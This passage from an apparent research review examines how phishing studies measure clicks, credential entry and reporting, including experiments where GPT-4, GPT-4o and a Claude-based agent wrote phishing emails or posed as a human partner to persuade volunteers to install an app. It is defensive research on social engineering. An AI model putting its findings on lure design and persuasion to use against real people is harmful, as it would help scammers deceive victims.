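| Benefits enrolment | 7.6% | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

Averaged over all ten lures, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The gap between the weakest and strongest lures was 29 points, about 17 times as large. The vacation policy lure drew four times as many clicks as the benefits enrolment lure, although both concern what employees get from their employer.

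An employer that changes the lure between tests can therefore produce almost any trend in click rates. If this hospital had sent the vacation message one month and the login message the next, the click rate in the control group would have fallen from 31% to 3.4% without any training. The same problem affects a comparison by Czybik and colleagues. Their generic password email had a click rate of 4%, compared with 5% and 7% for two password emails the university had sent in 2024. They suggest that staff may be getting better at spotting such messages, but also mention holidays and inactive accounts as possible explanations. The emails and recipients were different too, and any of these other factors could easily account for the fall.

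The hospital results also cast doubt on the generic baseline in the university study. The two weakest lures at the hospital were both about passwords and logins, and one of the university's two generic emails was a password message. The hospital results may not apply to a university, but a password message may be an easy baseline for AI to beat.

Researchers need to test many different phishing messages on many people to draw conclusions about AI phishing in general. Sending one generic email to 2,000 people gives a precise estimate of that email's click rate but little information about other generic emails.

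### Rating how difficult a lure is

The NIST Phish Scale is an attempt to make click rates more comparable. Raters count the cues that might give an email away, such as spelling mistakes or a suspicious address. They then judge premise alignment, which is how well the story fits the recipient's work and the messages they normally receive. The two ratings combine into a difficulty level:

| Cues | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
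|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Medium | Hard | Hard |
| Some | Easy to medium | Medium | Hard |
| Many | Easy | Medium | Medium |

"Hard" means hard to detect. A 10% click rate on hard lures would be less worrying than the same rate on easy ones.

Rozema and Davis tested the scale on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company, each of whom received one simulated phishing email. The click rate was 7.0% for easy lures, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. Training made no significant difference to clicks overall, as 10.5% of trained employees clicked, compared with 9.8% of a much smaller control group.

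They describe this as the first large-scale validation of the scale, but the ratings they publish don't fit the labels very well. Two lures that involved opening an attachment, a spreadsheet and a Word document, had the same number of cues and identical scores on both parts of the scale, but the researchers labelled the spreadsheet easy and the document hard. A message about software vulnerabilities had more cues than any other lure and low alignment, so it should have been easy, but they labelled it hard.

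Members of the company's security staff rated the lures, so their general judgement may have influenced the labels in ways that the scores do not capture. If so, the experiment still usefully shows that security staff can predict which lures will work, but it is much weaker evidence that another organisation could get the same predictions by following the scale's instructions.

The number of lures is again a limitation. All three medium lures were warnings about a restricted or non-compliant device, so the 8.7% click rate may reflect the use of device warnings more than medium difficulty. The statistical test treats each employee as a separate observation, so it can show that these groups of lures got different click rates, but not that hard lures in general get more clicks than easy ones.

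Difficulty accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in who clicked, even though the click rate roughly doubled from 7% to 15%, because most people in both groups did not click. Even if the scale works, it may help to compare campaigns but cannot predict what one employee will do.

Rozema and Davis recommend reporting click rates separately for each level of difficulty, and their reasoning doesn't depend on the exact ratings. Training vendors often let customers choose from a library of messages with no standard measure of difficulty, so a company can improve its results, deliberately or not, by picking easier messages.

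They also doubt that the scale will work as well for AI-written phishing. It relies partly on visible flaws, and a capable model makes few of them. If nearly every email has few such cues, only premise alignment will distinguish them, and almost all of them will be medium or hard under the scale's rules.

### One email or eight months of them

Most click rates describe a single email, but employees receive phishing repeatedly. Ho and colleagues also calculated a cumulative rate, the share of employees who had clicked at least once so far. It rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth. By then, 25.9% had clicked at least twice, 3.5% had clicked at least four times, and one employee had fallen for every email.

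The cumulative rate helps to test the idea that a few careless people cause most of the trouble. Across the whole study, employees clicked on about 12.7% of emails, and they received about 7.5 each. If everyone had been equally likely to click, and each click had been independent of the others, the share clicking at least once would have been

$$1 - (1 - 0.127)^{7.5} \approx 64\%$$

If instead the same people had kept clicking, and everyone who fell for a weaker lure had also fallen for the strongest one, the vacation message, the total would have been about 31%, the rate for that message alone. The actual figure of 56% is much closer to the first case. Some employees were more susceptible than others, but most who clicked did so only once or twice. Hundreds avoided seven emails in a row and then clicked on the eighth.

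This makes a single test a poor way to decide who needs training. It also makes a cumulative rate hard to interpret without the number of emails and the period they covered. The hospital's 56% and its average of 12.7% describe the same behaviour, and a headline could use either. A cumulative rate cannot fall, so an increase from one month to the next doesn't mean employees are becoming less careful.

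### What a click shows

Measuring clicks has an advantage over asking people what they would do, because a click is a real action. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants who evaluated AI-written phishing emails said they would open the link in 36.9% of responses, but they knew they were judging emails and had nothing to lose by saying so.

A click does not show that the person believed the message. Czybik and colleagues invited everyone who clicked to fill in a survey about why. Curiosity was the strongest motive on average, well ahead of wanting to avoid problems or gain something. Some said they had suspected something was wrong. Only 19 of the 498 people who clicked completed the survey, and they answered after learning that the email was an exercise, so their answers are weak evidence about the rest. Still, some people who click may not go on to type in a password.

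The word researchers use for a click can hide the uncertainty about whether it would lead to harm. Heiding and Lermen report that their emails "compromised" 11% of participants, but these 12 people only followed a link to a page explaining the study. In a real attack, some of them might have closed the page, and others might have been protected by their browser or bank. Ho and colleagues are more careful, and note that employees might perform differently if the study measured whether they entered a password or ran an attachment.

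Not clicking is ambiguous too. The person may have recognised the email as phishing, had no interest in the offer or never seen the message. In the experiment with 101 volunteers, up to 41 may not have been checking their email, and they are counted in the click rate the same way as people who spotted the deception.

How much a click matters depends on the attack. In a drive-by download, a web page installs malware by exploiting a flaw in the visitor's browser or device. The visitor doesn't have to do anything after clicking the link, so the click rate fully measures the employees' part in the attack. The attack can still fail if the device is up to date, as happened after most of the clicks in the NCSC case.

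Stealing a password takes at least one more human decision after the click. A password manager may also refuse to fill in the password on the wrong website, and a hardware security key can stop the attacker from logging in with a stolen password. Ho and colleagues recommend both, although neither would lower a click rate. Their lures covered drive-by downloads and password theft, and they counted a click as a failure in either case. Measuring only clicks is sensible for drive-by downloads, but an employee who clicks on a password-reset message can still notice something odd about the login page and leave.

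## Credential entry, payments and other compliance

Counting credential entry shows how many of the people who click on a phishing link carry on and type in a username and password.

### What the form records

In a simulated attack, the link opens an imitation login page. When a visitor submits the form, the server records who submitted it, and a careful researcher discards what they typed. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind at a large public university. The university's security team logged each entry as a yes or no, stored none of the text, and gave the researchers only anonymised data. People who submitted the form went straight to a page explaining that it was a test.

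Discarding what visitors type avoids building a list of working passwords that someone could steal, but it also means that nobody can check the entries. Someone who suspects a trick may submit nonsense to see what happens, and this will count as a surrendered password. Someone who types a username, becomes suspicious and closes the page will count as having entered nothing. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no measure misses this hesitation and suggest that later studies record partly completed forms and the time people take before submitting.

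False entries inflate the measured rate. The university recorded entries from 463 of 9,129 employees, or 5.1%. If one in five was false, the true rate would be 4.1%. A comparison between two emails would still be fair if both drew the same share of false entries, but a less convincing email might well draw a larger share, which would make it seem more effective than it was.

There is some evidence that most entries were sincere. Of the 463 people, 34 completed a questionnaire, rating their confidence in the sender's identity at 4.5 out of 5 on average. In the study by Czybik and colleagues, which counted no actions after the click, people who clicked mostly gave curiosity as their reason. Few people answered either survey and the emails were different, but it makes sense that filling in a form requires more trust in the email than following a link.

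How much a person loses also depends on what the form asks for. The emails at the university asked people to enter information about professional development, eclipse glasses or a job offer, and Bethany and colleagues describe the entries sometimes as login credentials and sometimes as data. An employee who gives away a password loses more than one who gives a name to reserve eclipse glasses.

### The case against counting clicks

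Josh Schwartz, a security director at Yahoo, argued in the company's *Phishing Test Click-Rate Metrics* (2021) for measuring whether people enter their passwords. People have hundreds of chances to click on a link each day, and much of their work depends on it. Training them not to click therefore means teaching them to distrust one of the most common actions in their jobs. Schwartz also thought that a click alone rarely did damage if an employer kept its devices up to date. The attacks his team saw most often tried to capture passwords or change where a payment went.

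His team therefore sent every clicker to a fake login page and calculated two rates. The susceptibility rate is the number of people who gave up their credentials divided by the number of emails sent. The capture rate is the same number divided by the number of people who reached the page. Yahoo expected a susceptibility rate between 0 and 20% and a capture rate above 50%. At the university, the rates were 5.1% and 44%.

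This approach doesn't count employees as failures if they click but refuse to enter a password. They have done what the employer needs, but a click rate groups them with the people who were fooled. The approach also removes the temptation to send lures that are easy to spot. Schwartz's team tried to get as many clicks as it could, because an attacker would.

The argument is convincing where password theft is the main threat, but some attacks never ask for a password. In the ICO case, an employee downloaded and ran a file, so counting passwords entered would have missed the attack. It would also miss someone changing a supplier's bank details in response to an email. Drive-by downloads need only a click, and Schwartz offered no figures for how rare they had become. He accepted that his advice depends on keeping software updated, and suggested that employers who don't should use their phishing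 tests to get staff to install updates. He also wrote that a test could count replies or downloads if those were closer to the attack an employer feared.

Credential entry can also overstate the danger. Multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity, may keep out an attacker who has only the password, though some second steps protect less well because a fake page can ask for a code too. Adding a second login step might therefore prevent most of the harm without changing the number of people who enter their credentials, whereas introducing password managers should reduce that number.

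### Clicks and entries in the same experiment

Bethany and colleagues counted both steps, which makes it possible to see whether the ranking of AI and human writers changes between them. The experiment simulated lateral phishing, in which an attacker writes from an account inside the organisation. A communications professional and GPT-4 each wrote emails on three topics from the same instructions. The researchers lightly edited the human versions so that the sender, subject, personalisation and urgency matched. The emails bypassed the university's filters, and each employee received one.

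| Topic and writer | Recipients | Clicked | Entered data | Entries as a share of clickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request from a supervisor, human | 1,541 | 21.7% | 10.6% | 49% |
| Request from a supervisor, AI | 1,490 | 21.3% | 11.1% | 52% |
| Eclipse glasses, human | 1,591 | 6.7% | 2.5% | 38% |
| Eclipse glasses, AI | 1,479 | 10.3% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Job offer, human | 1,520 | 4.5% | 1.2% | 26% |
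| Job offer, AI | 1,508 | 4.8% | 0.9% | 19% |
| **All human** | 4,652 | 10.9% | 4.8% | 44% |
| **All AI** | 4,477 | 12.2% | 5.4% | 44% |

For two of the three topics, the ranking of the human and AI emails changes between clicks and credential entries. The human supervisor email got slightly more clicks but slightly fewer entries than the AI version, and the job offer showed the opposite pattern. None of these differences is statistically significant, and the job offer entries came from only 18 people in one group and 14 in the other. The AI eclipse email did clearly better on both measures.

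Over all three topics combined, the AI-written emails got more clicks and more entries than the human-written ones, but not by enough to rule out chance. The difference was 1.2 percentage points for clicks (95% confidence interval about −0.1 to 2.5) and 0.6 points for entries (about −0.3 to 1.5). Bethany and colleagues mark the difference in clicks as significant, but their test statistic of 1.84 gives a *p*-value of about 0.07 in an ordinary two-sided test, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Detecting a difference of 0.6 points in entries would take about 20,000 people per group. Because each writer produced only three emails, even a study of that size would provide little evidence about AI and human writers in general.

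The choice of measure had a larger effect on the comparison between topics. Across both writers, the supervisor's request got 4.6 times as many clicks per recipient as the job offer, but about ten times as many entries. Measuring only clicks would identify the more dangerous lure but greatly understate the gap.

Which staff appear most at risk can also depend on the measure. Human resources and payroll employees had the highest click rate of any job group, at 14.3%, and the lowest entry rate, at 2.4%, but these rates come from only six clicks and one entry among 42 people. The rates for student workers are more reliable because there were 3,193 of them. Their click rate was close to the highest, at 14.1%, and their entry rate was the highest, at 6.8%.

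Brachten's (2025) Utrecht University master's thesis, *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, also measured both clicks and conversions, where a conversion means completing the action an email asks for. The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to personalise phishing emails at a professional services organisation. The AI-personalised emails did significantly better than generic ones on both measures, so the ranking was again the same for each. The choice of model made no significant difference.

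Utrecht University's *Welcome to our study on Generative AI effectiveness in email* describes a randomised trial with a control group that receives generic emails, but the thesis compares the AI emails with a historical benchmark. This weakens the comparison because the earlier emails may have used easier or harder lures, and the hospital study by Ho and colleagues showed how much lure difficulty can matter. The design also can't separate the effect of AI from that of personalisation, since a human could have personalised the emails too.

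Emails tailored to the organisation led to higher conversion rates than emails tailored to the individual, a more surprising result that doesn't depend on the benchmark. Brachten suggests that a very personal message may make people suspicious. That is plausible, but the interpretation depends on whether the rate is calculated among all recipients or only those who clicked. A lower rate among all recipients would mean that individual tailoring worked less well, but a lower rate among clickers could arise even if it worked better, because it might have persuaded more doubtful people to click.

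Some early figures from SoSafe, a security training company, show how easily this can mislead. B2B Cyber Security's *Successful phishing thanks to AI* reports that 21% of people clicked in emails written with ChatGPT 3.5, compared with 27% for human-written emails, but that 65% and 60% respectively went on to enter personal information. AI seems to win at the second step. If the second pair of figures are shares of clickers, however, the overall rates are

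$$0.21 \times 0.65 \approx 14\% \quad \text{for AI}, \qquad 0.27 \times 0.60 \approx 16\% \quad \text{for humans}$$

and the human emails collected more information. Security Management's *Een op de vijf mensen klikt op links in AI-gegenereerde phishing-mails*, a Dutch trade article, gives the 65% as a share of everyone who received the AI emails. That can't be right if only 21% clicked, because the form was on the linked page.

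### Comparing only the people who clicked

When researchers assign emails at random, the groups of recipients should be alike, but the people who click may differ between groups because different emails can attract different people. Comparing credential entry only among clickers therefore mixes the effect of the email with differences between the people who clicked.

Suppose a researcher sends a plain email to 1,000 employees and a tailored one to another 1,000. Each group contains 200 trusting people and 800 wary ones. Both emails lead to the same login page, where 60% of trusting visitors and 10% of wary visitors enter a password, regardless of which email they received.

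| | Plain email | Tailored email |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting people who click | 100 | 120 |
| Wary people who click | 40 | 240 |
| Trusting people who enter a password | 60 | 72 |
| Wary people who enter a password | 4 | 24 |
| **Entries as a share of clickers** | 64 of 140 (46%) | 96 of 360 (27%) |
| **Entries as a share of recipients** | 64 of 1,000 (6.4%) | 96 of 1,000 (9.6%) |

The tailored email captures 50% more passwords, but a far smaller share of the people who click go on to enter one. A researcher who looked only at clickers might conclude that tailoring makes people more careful at the login page. In this example, the share is lower because tailoring gets more of the wary people to click, and it doesn't change how anyone behaves at the login page.

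Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn political scientists about this mistake. Selecting or adjusting for something that the treatment may have changed distorts an experiment's results. A comparison of average gifts among donors would have the same problem if one message persuaded more people to donate. Advertisers face a related difficulty when they use clickers' purchases to predict what everyone who sees an advertisement would buy. *Large-scale Causal Approaches to Debiasing Post-click Conversion Rate Estimation with Multi-task Learning* (2019) describes the ideal solution as a dataset in which everyone has to click, and notes that nobody can collect one. A phishing researcher could come closer by putting volunteers directly in front of a fake login page, but the volunteers wouldn't have arrived there believing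 the email.

The bias can go in either direction. At the university, the supervisor's request got the most clicks and the highest rate of credential entry among clickers, 50% compared with 23% for the job offer. Perhaps the supervisor's request kept influencing people after they reached the form, or the job offer attracted people who were only curious. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

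This means Yahoo's capture rate can mislead a company that tracks it over time. A security team that makes its lures more convincing each year will probably bring employees who are more cautious to the page. The capture rate could then fall, which would look like progress, even as the number of stolen passwords rose. The susceptibility rate avoids this problem because it includes everyone who was sent the email, although it still depends on how hard the lure is to spot.

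Comparisons among clickers are fair when the random assignment happens after the click. For example, to find out whether a warning on the login page helps, a researcher could send everyone the same email, then show the warning to a random half of those who click. Researchers can also use rates among clickers to track a single email from one step to the next, as in the formula for expected harm.

### Installing an app after a week of messages

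Researchers can discard a password that a participant enters, but it's much harder to run an ethical experiment that tricks someone into sending money to a criminal, so they have to use a harmless request instead. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) used one to study romance-baiting, a scam in which criminals build an emotional relationship with the victim over weeks or months before steering them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment.

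Of the 32 volunteers recruited through a university and related networks, 22 finished the experiment. They believed they were in a study of online relationships with two human partners, but one partner was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o mainly for summaries and other supporting tasks. Participants texted each partner for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade them to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 10 participants (46%) and the human partners with 4 (18%).

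The totals alone don't show whether the AI's compliance rate was significantly higher, as Gressel and colleagues report. Everyone dealt with both partners, so the comparison depends on the people who installed only one of the two apps. If all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's, six people complied only with the AI and none only with the human. If the partners were equally persuasive, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If one of those four turned the AI down, the split would be seven to one and the probability would rise to 7%. If none of the four installed the AI's app, the probability would be 18%.

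A more basic problem with the comparison is that the human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with a different pretext. Some of the difference in results could reflect which app people wanted. The study could have avoided this by having the human partners and the AI each recommend the puzzle app to half of their participants and the productivity app to the other half.

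Other results from the experiment do favour the AI. Participants gave it significantly higher scores for overall trust (*p* = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Part of this advantage may have come from the AI always having time to reply, rather than from more persuasive messages, since the human partners were university staff who did the task as part of their jobs. A scammer would benefit from that availability too, so it belongs in a comparison of the two methods. The researchers also note that real scammers have far more practice than the human partners, who had six hours of training.

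The 46% is also hard to interpret on its own. It covers only people who completed the week, and ten others withdrew for lack of time or interest. Counting them as refusals would lower the rates to 31% for the AI and 13% for the human partners. Scam targets can lose interest too, and unlike the participants, they aren't instructed to chat for 15 minutes a day. The experiment had no group that received the request without a week of conversation first. Many people might install a free app because a study partner recommended it, so the figures don't show how much the relationship added.

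Gressel and colleagues say that installing an app involves much lower stakes than investing money, and that their figures don't predict financial loss. Their interviews with 145 people who had worked in or around scam operations suggest that installing an app is closer to an earlier step in the scam. Low-level workers build the victim's trust, then hand over to senior specialists who extract the money. An app installation may be a reasonable test of whether a victim is ready for that handover, but it can't show whether the specialist would succeed.

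Even this mild request required a good deal of deception. An ethics board approved the experiment because it judged the risks to be no greater than those of everyday online messaging. The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress, kept the conversations platonic and reviewed them twice a day. At the end, they told everyone the truth and gave them the option to delete their data. They reported no adverse events, although one participant wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". They limited the study to seven days, partly to avoid deeper attachments, so it could not test whether an AI can sustain a relationship for the months a real scam may last.

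## Reporting and suspicion

Employees who don't click on a phishing link are safe, but only those who recognise the email as a trick can warn others. A single early report can lead the security team to delete the email from every inbox, block the link and reset any passwords staff have given away.

People can also click first and report afterwards, so each email has four possible outcomes:

| | Reported | Not reported |
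|---|---|---|
| **Not clicked** | The employee is safe and has warned the security team | The employee is safe, but may not have seen or recognised the email |
| **Clicked** | The security team knows whose account and computer to check | The employee may have let an attacker in without anyone knowing |

The click rate and the reporting rate are not enough to fill in this table. In the NCSC case, staff clicked on 14 of the 50 delivered emails and reported 25, some of them after clicking. Between 12 and 25 emails got neither response, depending on how many got both.

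### Fifteen months of reports at one company

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied reporting at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT. The company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months and gave them a button for reporting suspicious messages. It recorded clicks, reports and "dangerous actions", such as submitting credentials or enabling an attachment's macros (small programs inside a document).

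Employees clicked on 5.7% of the 117,864 simulated emails, took the dangerous action on 4.1% and reported 9.4%. Reports therefore outnumbered dangerous actions by more than two to one. Among employees who took the dangerous action and didn't then see a training page, 6% reported the email straight away. If that share applied to everyone, 1,000 emails would have produced roughly these results:

| | Reported | Not reported |
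|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous action** | 91 | 868 |
| **Dangerous action** | 2 | 39 |

The largest group by far did nothing the company could record. Some of these people probably saw through the email and deleted it, but the company didn't track opens, so nobody knows how many.

The averages combine two groups of employees. Two thirds saw a warning above each simulated email that it looked suspicious, and they clicked on about 3.5% of the emails. The rest saw no warning and clicked on 10.1%. The warnings may also have prompted extra reports, in which case the 9.4% reporting figure is too high for a company that doesn't use them.

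Like click rates, the reporting rate depended on the lure. The least reported email drew 832 reports, from about 6% of recipients, and the most reported drew 2,538, from about 17%. An employer could therefore roughly triple its reporting rate by changing the message. Office staff who used computers for varied work reported more of the simulated emails they received (22%) than shop and branch workers who mostly used one program (7.6%).

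Employees kept reporting at a steady rate for all 15 months. Lain and colleagues also conclude that telling people they had correctly reported a phishing email encouraged them to report more, but their analysis is biased towards that result. The company had assigned the feedback at random, but the researchers then moved anyone in the feedback groups who had reported only legitimate emails into the comparison group, because those people had never received the praise. Someone who reports many emails is more likely to catch at least one phishing email, so this step left the more active reporters in the feedback groups. Comparing everyone by their original random assignment would have avoided the problem.

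### Low click rates without reporting rates

The telecoms company Verizon collects results from several large firms that run phishing simulations. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives a median click rate of 1.4% across 8,395 simulated email campaigns. The median was close to 2% for simulations that used text messages, voice calls or emails asking the target to phone back.

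Verizon describes this as a 40% increase but acknowledges that it had only 35 of these phone-based campaigns. That is very few for establishing a difference of 0.6 percentage points, especially if employers who test their staff by phone differ from those who use only email. A "click" is also an odd measure for a voice call, where success might mean that the employee gives the caller a password.

Verizon's median click rate of 1.4% is much lower than the 5.7% at the company Lain and colleagues studied, or the 12.7% at the hospital Ho and colleagues studied. The difference doesn't show that employees have become harder to fool, because Verizon's figure is the median of many campaigns, whose lures may have been easier to spot, while the other two are averages over all the emails in one organisation. Verizon's chapter on social engineering also gives no reporting rates alongside the click rates,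 so we can't tell from them whether a workforce spots phishing or just ignores its email. In either case, 986 of every 1,000 recipients might leave the link alone, but only a workforce that spots phishing would report a real attack.

### The race between a report and a compromise

A report protects other employees only if it arrives before they fall for the message. In the study by Lain and colleagues, about 10% of reports came within 5 minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes and 30% to 40% within 30 minutes. Employees reported only 9.4% of the emails, so they reported fewer than 1 in 100 within 5 minutes.

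In a large campaign, this can be enough. Suppose *n* people receive the same email at once and decide independently whether to report it. If *r* is the share who ever report it, and *F(t)* is the share of those reports that arrive by time *t*, then

$$P(\text{at least one report by time } t) = 1 - \bigl(1 - r\,F(t)\bigr)^n$$

Using the company's average reporting rate, and 35% for the share of reports within 30 minutes, gives these probabilities:

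| Recipients | Within 5 minutes | Within 15 minutes | Within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 17% | 31% | 49% |
| 100 | 61% | 85% | 96% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Lain and colleagues are more optimistic about a campaign that targets 100 people. They expect 8 to 25 reports, with one arriving within five minutes "with high probability". The formula gives a 92% chance of a report that early if 25% of recipients report the email, but only 55% if 8% do.

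The table also shows why collective reporting offers little protection against spear phishing. If an attacker writes to only one person in the accounts team, only that person can report the email. AI could make this worse even if it fooled no more people per email, because an attacker could send every employee a different message, and the security team would then find it harder to locate the rest after one report.

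It is a strong assumption that employees report independently of each other. The company sent its simulated emails at random times, so Lain and colleagues couldn't observe how people react when a whole office receives the same message at once. Employees might warn each other, which would speed up the first report, or each might assume somebody else had already reported it.

To come before the first compromise, a report also has to be made before the fastest victim acts. If people had fallen for the emails as quickly as others reported them, a report would have come first about 69% of the time, because there were 11,035 reports and 4,885 dangerous actions. Following a link probably takes less time than deciding to report the email, so the true figure may well be lower.

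Coming second can still be useful if the security team acts quickly. In an invented example, two companies each receive a phishing email addressed to 1,000 employees. At each company, 40 employees would eventually enter a password if nobody removed the email, and they would do so on the same schedule as the reports in the study.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who would report the email | 100 | 50 |
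| Time to first report | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time to check the report and remove the email | 28 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Email removed after | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Passwords entered before removal | 14 | 8 |

Company A has twice the reporting rate and a faster first report, but loses almost twice as many passwords. Employers that use reporting as a defence therefore need to measure the time from delivery to removal as well as the number of reports.

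At the company Lain and colleagues studied, software checked employees' reports first and left only about 1.5 emails a day for IT staff to handle. During the last five months, the reports identified 252 real large-scale phishing campaigns, with 28,830 emails in total. This is good evidence that employees notice attacks that get past the filter. It doesn't show how many compromises the reports prevented, because that depends on how many people would have fallen for the emails if they had stayed in the inbox.

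### More reports without better judgement

A rising reporting rate can mean that employees have become better at recognising phishing, or that they have started reporting more of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two. It requires both a hit rate, *H* (here, the share of phishing emails that people report), and a false alarm rate, *F* (the share of legitimate emails they report).

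The theory assumes that every email produces some level of suspicion, and that a person reports it if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. Phishing emails produce more suspicion on average, but the two kinds overlap. If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

where *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, so a higher value means that the person is better at telling phishing from legitimate email. Bias, *c*, describes the threshold. A negative value means that the person leans towards reporting, and a positive value means the person leans towards leaving emails alone.

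Suppose that a company runs an awareness campaign, and its staff then report more emails of both kinds:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 95% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| Bias (*c*) | 0 | −0.82 |
| Reports from 100 phishing emails | 80 | 95 |
| Reports from 1,000 legitimate emails | 200 | 500 |
| Share of reports that are phishing | 29% | 16% |

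The reporting rate for phishing rises by 15 points, but the staff are no better at telling phishing from legitimate email. A simulation that sends only phishing emails would show the higher reporting rate but not the 300 extra false alarms.

The company might still prefer the second situation. If software can easily dismiss most false alarms, catching 15 more phishing emails may be worth the extra reports, and Lain and colleagues argue for encouraging caution for this reason. The harm to employees is easier to overlook. Someone who reports a genuine invoice or benefits notice may also fail to act on it.

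The share of reports that turn out to be correct is an unreliable measure of judgement because it depends on how much phishing people receive. Lain and colleagues give an average accuracy of 68%. Pooling the published counts gives the same figure if reports of the company's own simulated emails count as correct. Among the 7,191 reports of other emails, 3,531 concerned harmless messages and 2,371 spam or unwanted newsletters, leaving about 18% that were presumably malicious. The company could therefore have raised its staff's apparent accuracy by sending more simulations.

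People who report few phishing emails may also be good at spotting them. About 21,000 employees reported the 3,531 harmless emails over 15 months, or one false alarm for every six people. If each employee received ten legitimate emails per working day, the false alarm rate would be about 0.005%. Together with the 9.4% hit rate, that would give a *d′* of about 2.6, far higher than in the awareness campaign example. This somewhat overstates the employees' ability, because most legitimate emails come from familiar senders and nobody would think of reporting them. But it suggests that the hit rate was low more because employees were reluctant to report emails than because they couldn't spot phishing.

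Training could move the threshold in the opposite direction. Employees who saw the company's voluntary training page after falling for an email went on to take 2,730 dangerous actions overall, compared with 2,155 in the group without it. In a later questionnaire, 43% of respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. That might reflect greater trust in the company's defences, although only 151 people completed the questionnaire.

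### Punishing people who click

CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, surveyed organisations about how they manage employees who make security mistakes. It found that 42% had issued disciplinary warnings for security breaches, 32% had reduced employees' access privileges and 15% had named and shamed them. Most organisations (88%) measured click rates to judge simulated phishing.

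CREST also ran a laboratory experiment in which participants who clicked on simulated phishing received a brief training message, a mandatory course or a loss of payment. All three improved behaviour compared with a control group. But people considered the course and the loss of payment relatively unfair, and both seemed to increase anxiety. CREST recommends brief training, which had neither drawback.

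It also warns that employees who fear punishment are unlikely to report attacks quickly, if at all. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. It measured only behaviour change, productivity and psychological wellbeing. The case against punishment on grounds of fairness and stress is therefore better supported than the claim that punishment suppresses reporting.

The results from Lain and colleagues suggest that fear is only part of the problem. Just 6% of the employees who fell for an email and saw no training page reported it straight away, even though the company had assured the researchers that it would not use the data to assess performance. Many of the others probably didn't realise what had happened, so a promise not to punish them would make no difference. Of those who did report, about 96% ticked a box to admit that they had opened the link or attachment. The box is a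 poor way to count clicks, though, because in 13% of all reports of simulated emails, people ticked it without having opened anything.

Even a small loss of reports from clickers could be costly, since these reports tell the security team which accounts to secure. To find out whether punishment causes such a loss, researchers could randomly assign departments to a no-blame policy or to sanctions. Comparing the reporting rate among clickers would be misleading, because sanctions may change who clicks. A better outcome is the number of people who click and don't report, as a share of everyone who received the email. Some invented results for 1,000 recipients show the difference:

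| | No-blame policy | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 100 | 80 |
| Clicked and reported | 30 | 4 |
| Clicked and did not report | 70 | 76 |

The sanctions reduce clicks by a fifth but increase the number of possible compromises that the security team doesn't know about. An employer that measured only clicks would regard the sanctions as a success.

### Asking people how suspicious they are

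Surveys can measure suspicion in people who neither click nor report. In *Engineered Persuasion*, 180 American workers supplied details about their jobs, which GPT-4o used to write phishing emails targeting them. The emails had four levels of personalisation, from using only the person's workplace to also using their name, job title, responsibilities, a coworker's name and a shared project. Participants made 1,436 judgements, rating how convincing each email was and choosing what they would do with it.

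The average rating rose from 56.6 out of 100 at the lowest level to 64.3 at the highest. The published figures for reporting, deleting and investigating cover only the responses in which people didn't choose to open the link. Recalculating them as shares of all responses gives the following:

| Chosen action | Least personalised | Most personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Open the link | 32% | 43% |
| Investigate | 33% | 30% |
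| Report | 25% | 16% |
| Delete | 10% | 11% |

Reporting fell by about 9 percentage points. The increase in people choosing the link would explain a little under half of that fall if everyone else had responded in the same proportions as before. The rest of the fall came from people who didn't choose the link, because a smaller share of them reported the message and larger shares deleted it or investigated. If the same thing happened at work, personalised phishing would do damage both by fooling more people and by producing fewer warnings from those it didn't fool.

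The participants' explanations suggest that personal details often made an email more convincing, but that wrong ones made them suspicious, as when a message asked someone who didn't write lesson plans to bring theirs. The channel was a more consistent warning sign. Of 62 comments on whether email was the right way to send such a message, 58 were negative, often because the request would normally have come by phone or Microsoft Teams.

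The survey's design limits what it shows about reporting. Participants could choose only one action, so nobody could investigate an email and then report it, and there was no option to ignore it. They also knew that every message was simulated phishing. Because there were no legitimate emails, the false alarm rate and *d′* cannot be calculated. Reporting may have fallen because participants were less suspicious or because they believed that deleting a personal message was enough.

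The percentages are also too high to use as forecasts. Participants chose to report a quarter of the least personalised emails, compared with the 9.4% that employees actually reported in the study by Lain and colleagues. Differences in the emails and the people may explain some of the gap, but reporting an email in a survey also takes no time away from work.

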